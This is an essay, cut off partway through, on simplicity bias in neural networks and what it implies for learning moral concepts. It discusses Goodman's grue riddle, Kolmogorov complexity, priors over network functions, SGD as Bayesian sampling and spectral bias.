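# Simplicity bias in neural networks and the learning of moral concepts

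## How can two moral rules agree on every past case and differ on the next?

Simplicity bias is a learner's tendency to fit its data with a function that is simple, by some stated measure, when other functions would also fit. Machine-learning researchers study it mainly in neural networks, the systems behind most current artificial intelligence. It bears on ethics because engineers train some of these networks on human moral judgements, in the form of collections of acts labelled with verdicts such as "wrong" or "permissible". An evaluative concept is one that people use to appraise, such as wrong, fair or cruel. Its extension is the set of all cases, past and future, to which it applies. That set is infinite, so a finite collection of verdicts leaves out most of it, and many different extensions fit the same collection. The extension a network learns depends partly on the collection and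 partly on the network.

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes numerical input, such as an encoded description of an act, passes it through layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear steps, and returns an output, such as a verdict on the act. The usual training method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The training program draws a small random batch of labelled cases and measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels. It then calculates which direction to change each parameter to reduce the error, shifts every parameter slightly in that direction, and repeats the process with a new batch. Engineers also set aside some labelled cases before training and score the finished network on them. This is called held-out testing, and it detects a network that has only memorised its training cases.

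### Grue and wrong*

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the underlying puzzle its best-known form in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), using the invented predicate "grue". A thing is grue if someone examines it before some future time t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Nothing has to change colour to be grue. If all the emeralds examined so far are green, they are all grue as well. So if the instances of a generalisation support it, these emeralds support both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", which disagree about every emerald still unexamined at t. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, uses a variant in which emeralds do turn blue, at the start of 2030, but the argument is much the same.

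The idea that a pattern can continue in more than one way was already familiar in 1955. Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, traces it back to Hume, who observed that bread could stop nourishing us even though it always has. Goodman's question is a little different. As Scorzato (2025) explains it in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, Goodman accepts that nothing justifies our confidence in the future, and asks why we still treat "green" as a legitimate conjecture but not "grue".

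In the moral counterpart, an act is wrong* if it is either wrong and of a kind that arose before the training data were collected, or permissible and of a kind that arose later. For simplicity, we assume that every act is either wrong or permissible. Two of the acts below are imaginary and involve a technology for copying memories that arrives after the data collection ends.

| Act | Kind of act | Wrong? | Wrong*? |
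|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing a neighbour's savings | earlier | yes | yes |
| Returning a lost purse | earlier | no | no |
| Selling a copy of someone's memories without her consent | later | yes | no |
| Giving a friend a copy of one's own memories | later | no | yes |

Every verdict in the training data concerns an act like those in the top two rows, where the columns agree. Evidence favours one rule over another only to the extent that it is more probable under that rule. Here both rules predict every recorded verdict with certainty, so however many verdicts there are, they don't change how probable one rule is relative to the other. A rule that matches human usage on every training case but departs from it on some others is a divergent extension. If only twenty cases lie outside the data, there are 2^20 ways to assign each a yes or a no, a little over a million, and only one of them matches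 human usage on all twenty.

(The analogy with grue is not perfect. Grue needs only a date, while wrong* also needs a way of sorting acts into kinds. Selling someone's memories is a new kind of act under one description and plain theft under another. Any fixed sorting will serve for the argument, but the sorting is part of the rule and takes some words to state.)

Held-out testing does not distinguish the two rules, because the held-out cases come from the same collection. Aaronson presents a relevant theorem from the "probably, approximately correct" (PAC) model of learning. It covers a learner that picks, from a class of |H| candidate rules including the true one, any rule consistent with m randomly drawn cases. If m is at least (1/ε) ln(|H|/δ), then with probability at least 1 − δ the chosen rule errs on at most a fraction ε of new cases. For a class of 2^100 rules, an error rate of one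 per cent and a confidence of 99 per cent, about 7,400 cases are enough. A learner that picks wrong* exceeds this standard, since it makes no errors on new cases from the same source. But the theorem applies only when the test cases come from the same distribution as the training cases, which Aaronson regards as the model's most serious drawback. He compares the learner to an undergraduate who prepares for an exam by solving last year's problems.

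### The description-length answer

Most people's first reaction is that wrong* is needlessly complicated, and description length gives us a way to measure that complication. The description length of a rule is the number of bits needed to state it in a particular language or code. A description-length prior gives a rule of length K a probability of about 2^(-K) before we see any verdicts. One reason for the exponential form is that if a machine reads its program one bit at a time, and a coin toss supplies each bit, any particular program of K bits turns up with probability 2^(-K). More generally, Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that codes and probability distributions correspond to one another, with shorter descriptions matching higher probabilities. Simplicity is therefore relative to a code, just as probability is relative to a distribution.

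Suppose that the human rule takes 100 bits to state and wrong* takes 110, because wrong* needs ten more bits for the clause about later kinds. The prior odds are then 2^(-100) to 2^(-110), or 1,024 to 1 in favour of the human rule. Both rules fit all the verdicts, so the verdicts don't change these odds. A learner that considers only these two rules therefore gives wrong* a probability of 1 in 1,025 at the end of training.

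This compares the human rule with only one alternative, but wrong* belongs to a family of rules that differ only in their cut-off date. Suppose the wording of the clause takes ten bits and the date takes ten more, which is enough to single out one of the 1,024 months (about 85 years) that follow the data collection. Each dated rule is then roughly a million times less probable than the human one, but all 1,024 together are only 1,024 times less probable. The human rule's advantage over the whole family therefore comes from the ten bits needed to word the clause, and the precision of the date contributes nothing.

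The length of a definition in English depends on which words English happens to have, so theorists use Kolmogorov complexity instead. This is the length of the shortest program that produces an object on a chosen universal machine, which is a machine that can imitate any other computer if given the right instructions. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s. No algorithm can compute it for every object, so it is a theoretical standard, not a tool for measuring moral rules directly.

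### Goodman's symmetry argument

Goodman replied that "grue" is more complex than "green" only for speakers who start with "green" and "blue." A thing is "bleen" if someone examines it before t and it is blue, or if nobody examines it before t and it is green. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen," and has no words for green and blue, would need to mention t to define "green": a thing is green if someone examines it before t and it is grue, or if nobody examines it before t and it is bleen.

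Norton compares the two pairs of definitions and shows that they are the same sentences with the colour words swapped, so every formal property of green has a matching property of grue. We can't break this symmetry by objecting that two green emeralds, one examined before t and one after, really are the same colour and two grue emeralds are not. The speaker has her own word for "same", and by that word the grue pair matches and the green pair does not.

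An act is permissible* if it is permissible and of an earlier kind, or wrong and of a later kind. Someone who starts with wrong* and permissible* can define an act as wrong if it is wrong* and of an earlier kind, or permissible* and of a later kind. (Selling the stolen memories is permissible* and of a later kind, so it is still wrong.) In her language wrong* takes 100 bits and wrong takes 110, so the same prior and the same verdicts give her odds of 1,024 to 1 in favor of wrong* over wrong.

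The trick also works without dates. In the general form Scorzato describes, one defines a new symbol Ξ so that all of a theory's hypotheses reduce to the single equation Ξ = 0. For any theory that fits the data, however strange, there is a language in which it is the shortest one available.

### How much the invariance theorem helps

The standard defence of Kolmogorov complexity against this is the invariance theorem. For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every object x,

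|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

The proof is that a program for V runs on U if we put an interpreter for V that U can execute in front of it, and the same method works for running U's programs on V. Neither interpreter's length depends on x, so c is the length of the longer one.

Aaronson finds this somewhat reassuring. A speaker of the grue language can define green once and reuse the definition, so her vocabulary adds only a fixed number of bits to her descriptions. Those bits matter less as the things she describes get longer, which is why Aaronson calls grue a "small-n effect".

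The theorem offers little reassurance when the choice is between wrong and wrong*, because the odds depend only on the difference between the two description lengths. If the human rule takes a million bits, adding a ten-bit clause lengthens it by only 0.001% but still changes the odds by a factor of 1,024. The two speakers above are also consistent with the theorem. Switching from one language to the other changes each description length by ten bits, which satisfies the inequality with c = 10 and is enough to reverse the ranking.

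Data would ordinarily offset such a constant. A rival that gives each recorded verdict a probability of one half loses a factor of two with every case, so a head start of ten bits is gone after ten cases. But wrong* loses nothing on any case in the collection, so finite data of this sort never offset the constant, and which rule is favored depends only on the starting language.

Once later kinds of act turn up, the theory limits the total error that a wrong rule can cause. Suppose a learner's penalty for each prediction is log2(1/p) bits, where p is the probability it gave to what happened. Sterkenburg proves that if a learner averages over many predictors and reweights them as it goes, its total penalty never exceeds that of any one predictor by more than log2(1/w) bits, where w is that predictor's starting weight. For our starred speaker, the human rule has a starting weight of 1/1,025,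 so her odd language adds about ten bits to her total penalty, however many cases follow. All ten come from the first act of a later kind, where she is more than 99.9 per cent confident of the wrong verdict. After that case she drops this particular rule, though she may still hold other wrong ones.

So a constant that is negligible in the long run can still make a learner confidently wrong about a moral question when data are limited. Sterkenburg, who doubts that the theory yields any universal notion of simplicity, points out that a given finite sequence's complexities on two machines can differ by any amount, depending on which machines one picks.

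### Where else the asymmetry might lie

If the length of definitions cannot separate green from grue, another criterion might. *Induction With and Without Natural Properties* (Thorn and Schurz, 2024) reviews the main attempts to find one. Rudolf Carnap and later Richard Swinburne gave priority to predicates that one can apply without knowing where or when a thing is. This demotes grue, but it also demotes harmless predicates such as "born in France", even though a pollster can estimate from a random sample how many members of a group were born there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectibility* gives another example, the concept of occurring within 30 milliseconds of the big bang. Ordinary morality also has concepts that depend on dates. For example, a promise to keep a secret until June makes telling it wrong in May and permissible in July.

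Frank Jackson's 1975 condition suits the moral case better. He proposed that a property is fit for projection only if the things in the sample would still have had it outside the sample. A green emerald would still have been green if nobody had examined it, but it would not have been grue. Likewise, a theft would still be wrong if people had only just invented theft, but it would not be wrong*. Thorn and Schurz agree that something like this condition may be necessary but deny that it is sufficient. One can always construct a predicate that satisfies it by listing an exact description of each thing in the sample and then adding whatever one likes for everything else.

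Thorn and Schurz also raise a difficulty that matters more for a machine than for a person. Wolfgang Freitag suggested that grue fails because our evidence for it is indirect. We know that an emerald is grue only by seeing that it is green and knowing the date. Thorn and Schurz imagine an agent that directly perceives things as grue or bleen. That agent's evidence for greenness is indirect, so by Freitag's criterion, it should project grue.

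They answer that inference with gruesome predicates is unreliable under ideal conditions, where samples are drawn at random from the whole domain and the properties of its members don't depend on which ones are sampled. Moral training data can't be a random sample of the whole domain, because nobody can draw a case of a kind that does not exist yet. If someone could, the human verdict on that case would distinguish wrong from wrong*, and there would be no riddle to solve.

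Norton replies that the inference to green is justified by a fact about gems rather than about words. Gems of one type generally share their physical properties, including colour, but they don't consistently share grue-like properties. If someone rewrote all of science in the grue vocabulary, so that no fact remained to break the tie, Norton argues that we would have good reason to regard the two sciences as one theory in two notations. Aaronson similarly says that grue goes "against the grain of the world". In the moral case, selling a person's memories is wrong because of what it does to her and because she did not agree to it, and neither reason depends on when such sales began.

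For a human, this is probably the right answer. But a learner that has only verdicts can use the irrelevance of dates only if harm and consent are already easier for it to represent than a mixture of harm, consent and novelty. Scorzato notes that no general solution has won wide acceptance in seventy years. His own proposal ties a theory's complexity to the quantities scientists can measure directly. It is hard to see how to apply that to moral concepts, because the nearest thing to a measurement of wrongness is a human verdict, and every verdict so far fits wrong* as well as it fits wrong.

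### Gruesome and shortcut extensions

Wrong* is a gruesome extension, meaning a divergent extension that follows the human rule except under an added condition, and so takes longer to state in our vocabulary. A more ordinary example is the rule that breaking a promise is wrong unless the person made it through a medium nobody had used when the data were collected. Under this rule, every broken promise in the data is wrong, but breaking a promise made through a new medium is not.

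A learner can also adopt the wrong rule for reasons that have little to do with Goodman. Suppose that in a training collection, the description of every wrong act mentions blood, blows or screaming, and no description of a permissible act does. Then the rule "wrong if the description mentions violence" matches all the verdicts. But under this rule, a surgeon's operation is wrong, and a nephew may gently talk his aunt out of taking her medicine so that he inherits sooner. This is a shortcut extension, a divergent extension that is easier for the learner to encode than the human rule because it uses a feature that merely accompanied the verdicts in training. Detecting violent words requires a much simpler mechanism than working out who intended what and who agreed to it.

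A bias towards simplicity counts against the promise-breaking rule, at least if the learner's vocabulary is anything like ours, and in favour of the rule about violent words. How strongly it does either depends on what the learner can encode easily, and on how long the human rule is by that standard. Goodman's speaker could tell us which words she started from, but a network has no list of starting words, so the only way to find out which functions are easy for it to encode is to examine the functions that networks compute.

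## Do randomly drawn parameters favour simple functions?

One way to study a neural network's biases without training it is to set its parameters at random, record which function it computes, and repeat this millions of times. If some functions appear repeatedly and others never appear, the network has a bias that does not come from data.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, gave this procedure its vocabulary. The parameter-function map is the map from a network's parameter values to the function the network then computes. Many settings of the parameters give the same function, and the prior P(f) is the probability that a random setting gives the function f:

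P(f) = ∫ 1[N(θ) = f] p(θ) dθ.

Here θ is a setting of all the parameters, p(θ) is the distribution the experimenter draws θ from, N(θ) is the resulting function, and the bracket equals 1 if that function is f and 0 otherwise.

A small example shows how a bias towards simple functions can arise without anyone designing it. A single unit has two yes/no inputs, x and y (1 for yes, 0 for no), and outputs yes when ux + vy + c is above zero. If u and v can each be 1 or −1, and c can be −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 or 1.5, there are 16 possible settings. Four of them always output yes, and four always output no. Eight other functions, such as "yes if both inputs are yes", get one setting each. The remaining six of the 16 possible functions, including "yes if exactly one input is yes", get none. If all settings are equally likely, each constant function therefore has a prior of 1/4, while "yes if both inputs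 are yes" has a prior of 1/16.

### The coding-theorem argument

There is a general reason to expect something like this. If coin tosses supply a universal machine's program, an output x appears with probability at least 2^(-K(x)), where K(x) is its Kolmogorov complexity, because the tosses may happen to spell out its shortest program. In 1974 Leonid Levin proved that the probability isn't much higher than that either:

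2^(-K(x)) ≤ P(x) ≤ 2^(-K(x) + c),

where c does not depend on x. This is the coding theorem. It doesn't apply directly to a neural network, which always finishes its calculation and cannot imitate every other computer.

Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived a weaker version for ordinary computable maps. Suppose we have such a map, g, and know the size n of its input space. A short program can run every input through g and tally how often each output appears. It can then give each output a codeword, with shorter codewords for more frequent outputs. A standard coding method makes the codeword for x about 1 + log2(1/P(x)) bits long, so an output that appears once in 1,024 times gets 11 bits. The tallying program and the codeword together are a complete description of x, which means that the shortest description of x can't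 be much longer than the codeword. Rearranging gives

P(x) ≤ 2^(-K(x | g, n) + c),

where K(x | g, n) is the length of the shortest description of x for someone who already has g and n. In other words, a complicated output can't be frequent, because its frequency would earn it a short codeword and then it would not be complicated.

This bound still depends on g. To remove that dependence, Dingle and colleagues require the map to be simple, meaning that describing g and n takes far fewer bits than describing a typical output. This condition matters most for our purposes because, without it, a map could have some odd output built into its instructions, just as a starting language can have a short word for wrong*.

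The other conditions are milder. The inputs must far outnumber the outputs, there must be many outputs, and the map must be nonlinear. It must also not produce a lot of outputs like the digits of π, which a short program can generate but which look random to a compression program. This last requirement is there because nobody can compute K(x), and researchers substitute an estimate based on compression. With that substitution, the bound in the form that the work on networks uses is

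P(f) ≲ 2^(-aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is now the estimated complexity of the function f, and a > 0 and b depend on the map but not on f. Dingle and colleagues tested the general bound on several maps from outside machine learning. In one of them, RNA sequences 55 letters long fold into shapes, and fewer than 0.1 per cent of the possible shapes account for half of the sequences. The probability of a shape fell with its complexity about as fast as the bound predicts. A more recent list of systems with this kind of bias, in *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity*, includes protein structures, finite state machines and deep neural networks.

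The bound is only an upper limit, and a map that gave every output the same probability would also satisfy it. Valle Pérez and colleagues note that the argument shows what pattern a bias would follow if there is one, but does not prove that a map is biased. Finding out whether networks are biased therefore requires sampling.

A map can also be biased without favouring simple outputs. Dingle and colleagues filled a 32-by-32 grid with random entries of 1 and −1, multiplied it by strings of 32 bits, and turned each number in the result into a 0 or a 1 according to its sign. More than half of the inputs mapped to fewer than 0.1 per cent of the outputs, but the frequent outputs were no simpler than the rare ones. The grid takes too many bits to describe, so the map fails the condition that it be simple. In a second version, each row repeated the row above it, shifted by one place, so the first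 row determined the whole grid. This version favoured simple outputs, but only when the first row was very simple.

This result need not apply to neural networks, even though one layer of a network does roughly the same thing, multiplying by a grid of numbers and applying a threshold. These experiments kept the grid fixed and varied its inputs. In the parameter-function map, the weights vary and only the plan of the network (how many layers, how many units, what each unit does) is fixed. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that this plan is simple enough to meet the condition.

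### A network with seven yes/no inputs

To measure P(f), a researcher needs a network that can compute only a manageable variety of functions. The standard example has seven yes/no inputs and one yes/no output. The inputs can be combined in 2^7 = 128 ways, so a function is a table of 128 answers, written as a string of 128 bits. There are 2^128 such strings, or about 3 × 10^38. We might think of the inputs as seven features of an act, such as whether it caused harm and whether the person affected agreed to it. Each function is then a complete moral rule for a world in which nothing else matters. In this world, an experimenter can write down a rule's entire extension.

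In 2018, Valle Pérez and colleagues drew up to ten billion random settings for a network of this kind with two hidden layers of 40 ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. When the team ranked the functions by how often they appeared, the function at rank r had a probability of about 1/(r × ln 2^128). By this formula, the most frequent function appears about once in 89 draws, whereas any particular function would appear about once in 3 × 10^38 draws if all were equally likely. The formula has no adjustable constants and implies that P(f) varies over some 39 orders of magnitude, but ten billion draws can reveal only the top ten or so, and the rest is extrapolation. Changing the distribution of the random parameters made very little difference.

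All the functions that came up often were simple. The main measure of simplicity was Lempel-Ziv complexity, which counts the distinct patterns that a compression method adds to its dictionary as it reads a string. A string such as 010101... needs far fewer entries than a record of coin tosses. How well this count approximates Kolmogorov complexity is a separate question. Measuring complexity by the size of the smallest logical formula for the function gave similar results.

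This was good evidence of a bias, but it left open whether the bias is the reason that trained networks do well on new cases. Nobody could test this by weakening the bias, because the spread of the random weights hardly affects it in ReLU networks. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) got around this by using units that apply the tanh function, which squeezes any number into the range between −1 and 1. Their networks had ten hidden layers of 40 units. They drew the weights from a bell curve around zero and varied its width, σw, from 1 to 8.

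Near zero, tanh is almost a straight line, so when the weights are small, similar inputs stay similar as they pass through the layers. When the weights are large, most units sit close to −1 or 1, and a slight difference between two inputs can push a unit from one end to the other. Over ten layers these differences grow until similar inputs receive unrelated answers. Physicists call this the chaotic regime. Mingard and colleagues show that in the extreme case of infinitely many infinitely wide layers and ever larger weights, the answers are like independent coin tosses, so every function is equally likely.

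They drew 10^8 random settings for each width. At σw = 1 the prior was close to that of a ReLU network, with the same steep preference for simple functions, and the preference weakened as σw increased. They then trained networks of both kinds on target functions ranging from very simple to very complex. For each target, they picked 64 of the 128 inputs at random, trained the network until it got all 64 right, and tested it on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 random starting points per target.

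About 2 × 10^19 functions agree with any given set of 64 answers. A learner that picks among them at random gets half of the remaining inputs wrong on average, whatever the target. On simple targets, the σw = 1 networks did much better than this, and significantly better than the σw = 8 networks. On very complex targets, both did badly. The networks had the same amount of data, architecture and training method, and differed only in the scale of their starting weights.

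The two kinds of network also made different mistakes. With σw = 1, the function that training most often returned was typically simpler than the target, and with σw = 8 it was typically more complex. In a related test with 100 training inputs and 10,000 samples, the σw = 1 network returned no function with a complexity above about 70, and the σw = 8 network returned none below that. If moral verdicts behave at all like these tables, a network with the usual bias and too little data will tend to learn a rule that is too simple, so its errors will tend towards shortcut extensions rather than gruesome ones.

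Mingard and colleagues found the same pattern with photographs and handwritten digits. Networks of 200 units per layer made more errors as σw and the number of layers increased, and random draws at larger σw gave more complex functions. These systems are too large for the full calculation, so the argument here relies on their similarity to the small system. Scrambling a quarter or a half of the digit labels, which makes the target more complex, narrowed the gap between the more and less biased networks, as in the small system.

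A function can be simple and still almost never appear when parameters are drawn at random. Mingard and colleagues compared two functions of five inputs instead of seven, so that each function is a string of 32 bits. One string repeats 0011 and copies one of the inputs. The other repeats 1001 and answers yes when two particular inputs agree. Both are very regular, but the second did not appear once in 10^8 draws, and a σw = 1 network that had seen 16 of its 32 answers did not generalise very well to the rest.

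The bound allows this because it is only an upper limit. According to *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, outputs far below the limit come from unusually simple inputs, and because most inputs are complex, these outputs have a limited share of the total probability. That is less reassuring if the function we care about is one of the exceptions. Many ordinary moral rules require two things to agree. For example, a surgeon may do to a patient only what the patient consented to. More data can make up for a poor prior, though. With seven inputs and 100 training cases, the network learned the corresponding 1001 function well.

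### Why a strong bias can still be too weak

Mingard and colleagues estimate that the σw = 8 network's prior for the very simplest functions is about 10^25 times the average over all functions. That is hardly a weak preference, so it is puzzling that the network generalises badly even when the target is simple.

This is because complex functions are so numerous. There are about 2^K functions of complexity K, since each extra bit of description doubles the number of functions one can describe. Let P(K) be the probability that a random draw gives any function of complexity K. It equals the number of such functions multiplied by the prior of each. If the prior falls as 2^(-K), then P(K) is 2^K × 2^(-K) = 1, up to a constant, so it is the same at every level of complexity. If the prior falls only slightly more slowly, as 2^(-0.8K) for example, P(K) grows as 2^(0.2K). The table shows this for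 three levels of complexity, with P(20) set to 1.

| Complexity K | Number of functions | P(K) if P(f) falls as 2^(-K) | P(K) if P(f) falls as 2^(-0.8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2^20 | 1 | 1 |
| 70 | 2^70 | 1 | 1,024 |
| 120 | 2^120 | 1 | about 1 million |

In the last column, any one function at K = 20 is about 10^24 times more probable than any one function at K = 120. A random draw is still a million times more likely to land at K = 120, because there are so many more functions there. The measured priors look like these two columns. For σw = 1, P(K) is nearly flat, and for σw = 8 it climbs steeply towards the complex end. (Lempel-Ziv units are not exact bits, but the argument only needs the prior to fall about as fast as the number of functions grows.)

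The dated versions of wrong* showed the same cancellation on a small scale, and a flat P(K) means that it happens at every level of complexity. A random draw from such a prior produces a complicated function about as often as a simple one, even though each particular complicated function is very improbable.

Once there are data, Bayes' rule says what to expect of a learner with this prior. If S is the training set and P(S) is the total prior of all the functions that fit it, then

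P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S) if f fits S, and 0 if it does not.

A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m random training cases with probability roughly (1 − ε)^m. If it is wrong on a quarter of the inputs, its chance of fitting 64 cases is about one in a hundred million. So the data quickly rule out functions that are badly wrong, and with a flat P(K) there isn't a large mass of complicated functions to replace them.

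A function that differs from the target on only one of the 128 inputs will fit half of all possible training sets of 64. Whenever it fits, its odds against the target are exactly the prior odds. The same is true of wrong*, except that in this experiment a larger training set would eventually include the input the function gets wrong, because the experimenters pick training cases at random from all 128 inputs.

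Mingard and colleagues tested how well this picture predicts real training. They multiplied the measured P(K) by an estimate of how well the best functions at each complexity fit the data, then compared the result with the complexities of the functions that trained networks learned. They measured the mismatch using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. It averaged 0.27 between prediction and training in one set of comparisons and 0.28 in the other, compared with 2.26 between the σw = 1 and σw = 8 networks. The prediction is good but not exact, and the difference between the predicted and observed averages was statistically significant in nearly every case.

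Simplicity is not a good guide in general. The "no free lunch" theorems imply that all learners do equally badly on average across every possible target, so a network that does well on simple targets must do worse than chance on some others. For example, with five inputs, the σw = 1 network did worse than a random guesser on parity, the function that depends on whether the number of yes inputs is odd or even.

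### Does training draw from the same prior?

Engineers train networks using SGD, which moves from a random starting point towards lower error, rather than drawing parameters at random until a setting fits. SGD could in principle favour quite different functions from those that random draws favour. In 2018 Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed that SGD samples the settings with zero training error more or less evenly, and they called this assumption informal.

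In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested the assumption. They compared two probabilities for the same function f and training set S. The first is the probability that a network trained with SGD to zero error on S computes f. The second, the Bayesian probability, is the probability that randomly drawn parameters give f, counting only the draws that fit S. Random draws fit a realistic training set too rarely to sample directly, so they estimated the Bayesian probability from the mathematics of infinitely wide networks, whose random outputs follow a well-understood distribution called a Gaussian process. They tested three architectures, including convolutional networks, on data that included film reviews and images of digits and clothing.

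The two probabilities were strongly correlated, and SGD mostly found the small set of functions that had high Bayesian probability. They concluded that SGD "is not itself the primary source of inductive bias" in deep networks, and that to first order it behaves like a Bayesian sampler. Chiang and colleagues also argued in 2023 that generalisation "can be explained without the implicit bias of gradient descent".

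Mingard and colleagues review a substantial literature on the other side. Theorists have proved that, for linear models with separable data, SGD converges to the solution that leaves the widest margin between the two classes. A sampler that drew evenly from all the solutions that fit the data would not single that one out. Batch size also matters. Networks trained with small batches have scored up to 5 per cent better than the same networks trained with large ones, although longer training seems to close much of that gap.

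The comparison with Gaussian processes is also limited, because an infinitely wide network of this kind does not change its internal features as it learns, whereas an ordinary network does. Mingard and colleagues accept that feature learning probably helps explain why trained networks outperform other methods on large data sets, and that SGD probably makes feature learning possible.

I find the most telling evidence in their own supplementary experiments.

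With ReLU units, the prior P(f) does not depend on the spread of the starting weights. If training only sampled from that prior, the spread should not affect the trained network either. With cross-entropy, the usual error measure for classification, it has almost no effect. But when Mingard and colleagues trained the same networks to minimise the squared distance from targets of 1 and −1, those that started with large weights generalised worse. They attribute this to the fixed targets, which introduce a scale, so that a network with large starting weights ends up at solutions with a small margin.

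This shows that the prior over yes/no functions doesn't determine the outcome by itself. It doesn't refute the Bayesian picture altogether, because a calculation that used the raw outputs, not just the yes or no, might well predict the same effect. It also suggests some caution about the tanh experiment, where widening the distribution of initial weights changes the starting point of training as well as the prior.

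Mingard and colleagues want to explain why networks with far more parameters than data points generalise at all, and a few per cent of accuracy matters little for that question. But a moral rule and a divergent extension of it often agree on almost every case, so an effect of the optimiser that is too small to explain why networks generalise could still determine which of the two a network learns.

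### How far the result extends to transformers

Most of these measurements come from small, fully connected networks, in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. There is less evidence for transformers, the networks used in current language models, which process text as a sequence and learn which earlier words to draw on at each point. In 2022, Bhattamishra and colleagues studied transformers on Boolean functions and measured complexity by sensitivity, which is how readily a function's answer changes when one input flips. According to Mingard and colleagues' account of this study, random parameters tended to give functions of low sensitivity, as they do in fully connected networks, and sensitivity correlated well with other measures of complexity. This fits with the small networks' trouble with parity, which is the most sensitive Boolean function.

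That result concerns small tables of yes/no answers, which are very different from a model that reads a description of an act in English. Part of the difference is scale, and the evidence on scale is fairly encouraging. Mingard and colleagues also trained fully connected networks with 128 inputs on at most 16,384 of the 2^128 possible cases. The σw = 1 networks still learned a target that depended on a single input, but they could not learn a random target from that amount of data.

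The same team has since made more cautious claims about large language models. The 2023 preprint of *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* stated that simplicity bias plays an important role in models such as GPT-4. The journal version says only that it may do so, and attributes much of the recent progress to biases from the optimiser.

Moral learning raises a further difficulty, because engineers usually train a language model on moral verdicts starting from parameters that earlier training on a great deal of text has shaped. The prior that matters is then the distribution of functions close to those parameters, which random draws from a bell curve don't measure. The earlier training might have made harm and consent very easy to encode, and it might have done the same for violent words.

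## Does training find simple functions before complex ones?

Drawing parameters at random produces a function in one step, whereas training takes a network through thousands of intermediate functions before it reaches one that fits the data. The order of these functions matters because error drives training. Once a network has learned a rule that gets every verdict right, very little error remains to push it towards a different one, so the first adequate rule it learns has a large advantage.

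### Why some errors shrink faster than others

Spectral bias is the tendency of gradient training to fit slowly varying components of a function before rapidly varying ones. The standard explanation starts from a simplified network whose outputs change in proportion to changes in its parameters. Very wide networks behave roughly like this because each parameter needs to move only slightly during training.

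Let r be the list of the network's errors on its training cases (output minus correct answer), and let the loss be half the sum of their squares. Let J be the table that records how much each output changes when each parameter changes. With small steps and a learning rate η, the parameters θ move at the rate

dθ/dt = −η Jᵀr.

The outputs move by J times as much, so

dr/dt = −η JJᵀr = −η Kr.

The table K = JJᵀ is called the kernel. Its entry for two cases is large when the same parameters affect both outputs in the same way, so that training on one case also moves the other. In the simplified network K never changes. An eigenvector of K is a pattern of errors v_i that K only rescales, so that Kv_i = λ_i v_i, and the number λ_i is its eigenvalue. If c_i is the amount of that pattern in the current errors, then

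dc_i/dt = −η λ_i c_i, and therefore c_i(t) = c_i(0) e^(−η λ_i t).

Each pattern of error shrinks at a rate set by its eigenvalue. If two patterns have eigenvalues of 1 and 0.01, then at ηt = 5 the first has shrunk to 0.7 per cent of its initial size (e^(−5)) and the second to 95 per cent (e^(−0.05)). The second takes a hundred times as long to shrink by the same proportion.

According to *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024), the patterns with large eigenvalues are strongly biased towards simplicity in commonly used architectures. This is roughly because similar inputs share parameters, so their corrections add up when their errors are the same and mostly cancel when their errors are opposite.

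We can see the effect in an invented collection of ten surgical operations, with 1 for permissible and −1 for wrong. Nine patients agreed, the tenth refused, and the descriptions are otherwise much alike. Suppose the kernel is 0.109 between a case and itself and 0.099 between any two different cases. The pattern in which all ten errors are equal then has an eigenvalue of 1, and any pattern in which they sum to zero has an eigenvalue of 0.01. If every output starts at zero, the formula gives these values:

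| ηt | Each operation the patient agreed to | The operation the patient refused |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 0.88 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.93 | −0.34 |
| 500 | 1.00 | −0.99 |

The network first learns that operations are permissible, and it applies this to the refused operation too. It doesn't get that case right until ηt is about 59.

### Waves, digits and photographs

Ordinary networks are not exactly linear in their parameters, so the prediction needs testing. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a ReLU network with six layers of 256 units on 200 evenly spaced points from a sum of ten sine waves. The slowest wave completed 5 cycles over the interval and the fastest 50. The network fitted the slow waves first, even when the height of the waves rose with their frequency from 0.1 to 1, so that the fastest wave contributed the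 most to the initial error.

Shifting the parameters slightly in random directions after training damaged the fast waves much more than the slow ones. This suggests that the settings that produce fast waves occupy a small volume of parameter space, which agrees with the results from random draws.

Another experiment added noise to the labels of handwritten digits. Slowly varying noise hurt performance on clean labels, but rapidly varying noise did little harm to the best score because the network fitted the true labels before the noise. If moral verdicts behave the same way, an annotator's stray mistakes matter less early in training than a consistent slant. But a real moral exception can look just like a stray mistake, since both are isolated verdicts that disagree with those on similar cases, so the network would learn the exception late too.

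The bias depends on the design of the network. In *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022), networks with ReLU or tanh units showed the bias, but networks with a triangular "Hat" activation did not.

Frequency is hard to measure for photographs. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, asked instead how much of a network's success a linear classifier can explain. A linear classifier takes one weighted sum of the pixels and compares it with a threshold. Their measure starts from I(F; Y), the information that the network's answers F carry about the labels Y, and subtracts whatever remains once we know the linear classifier's answers L:

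μ(F; L) = I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L).

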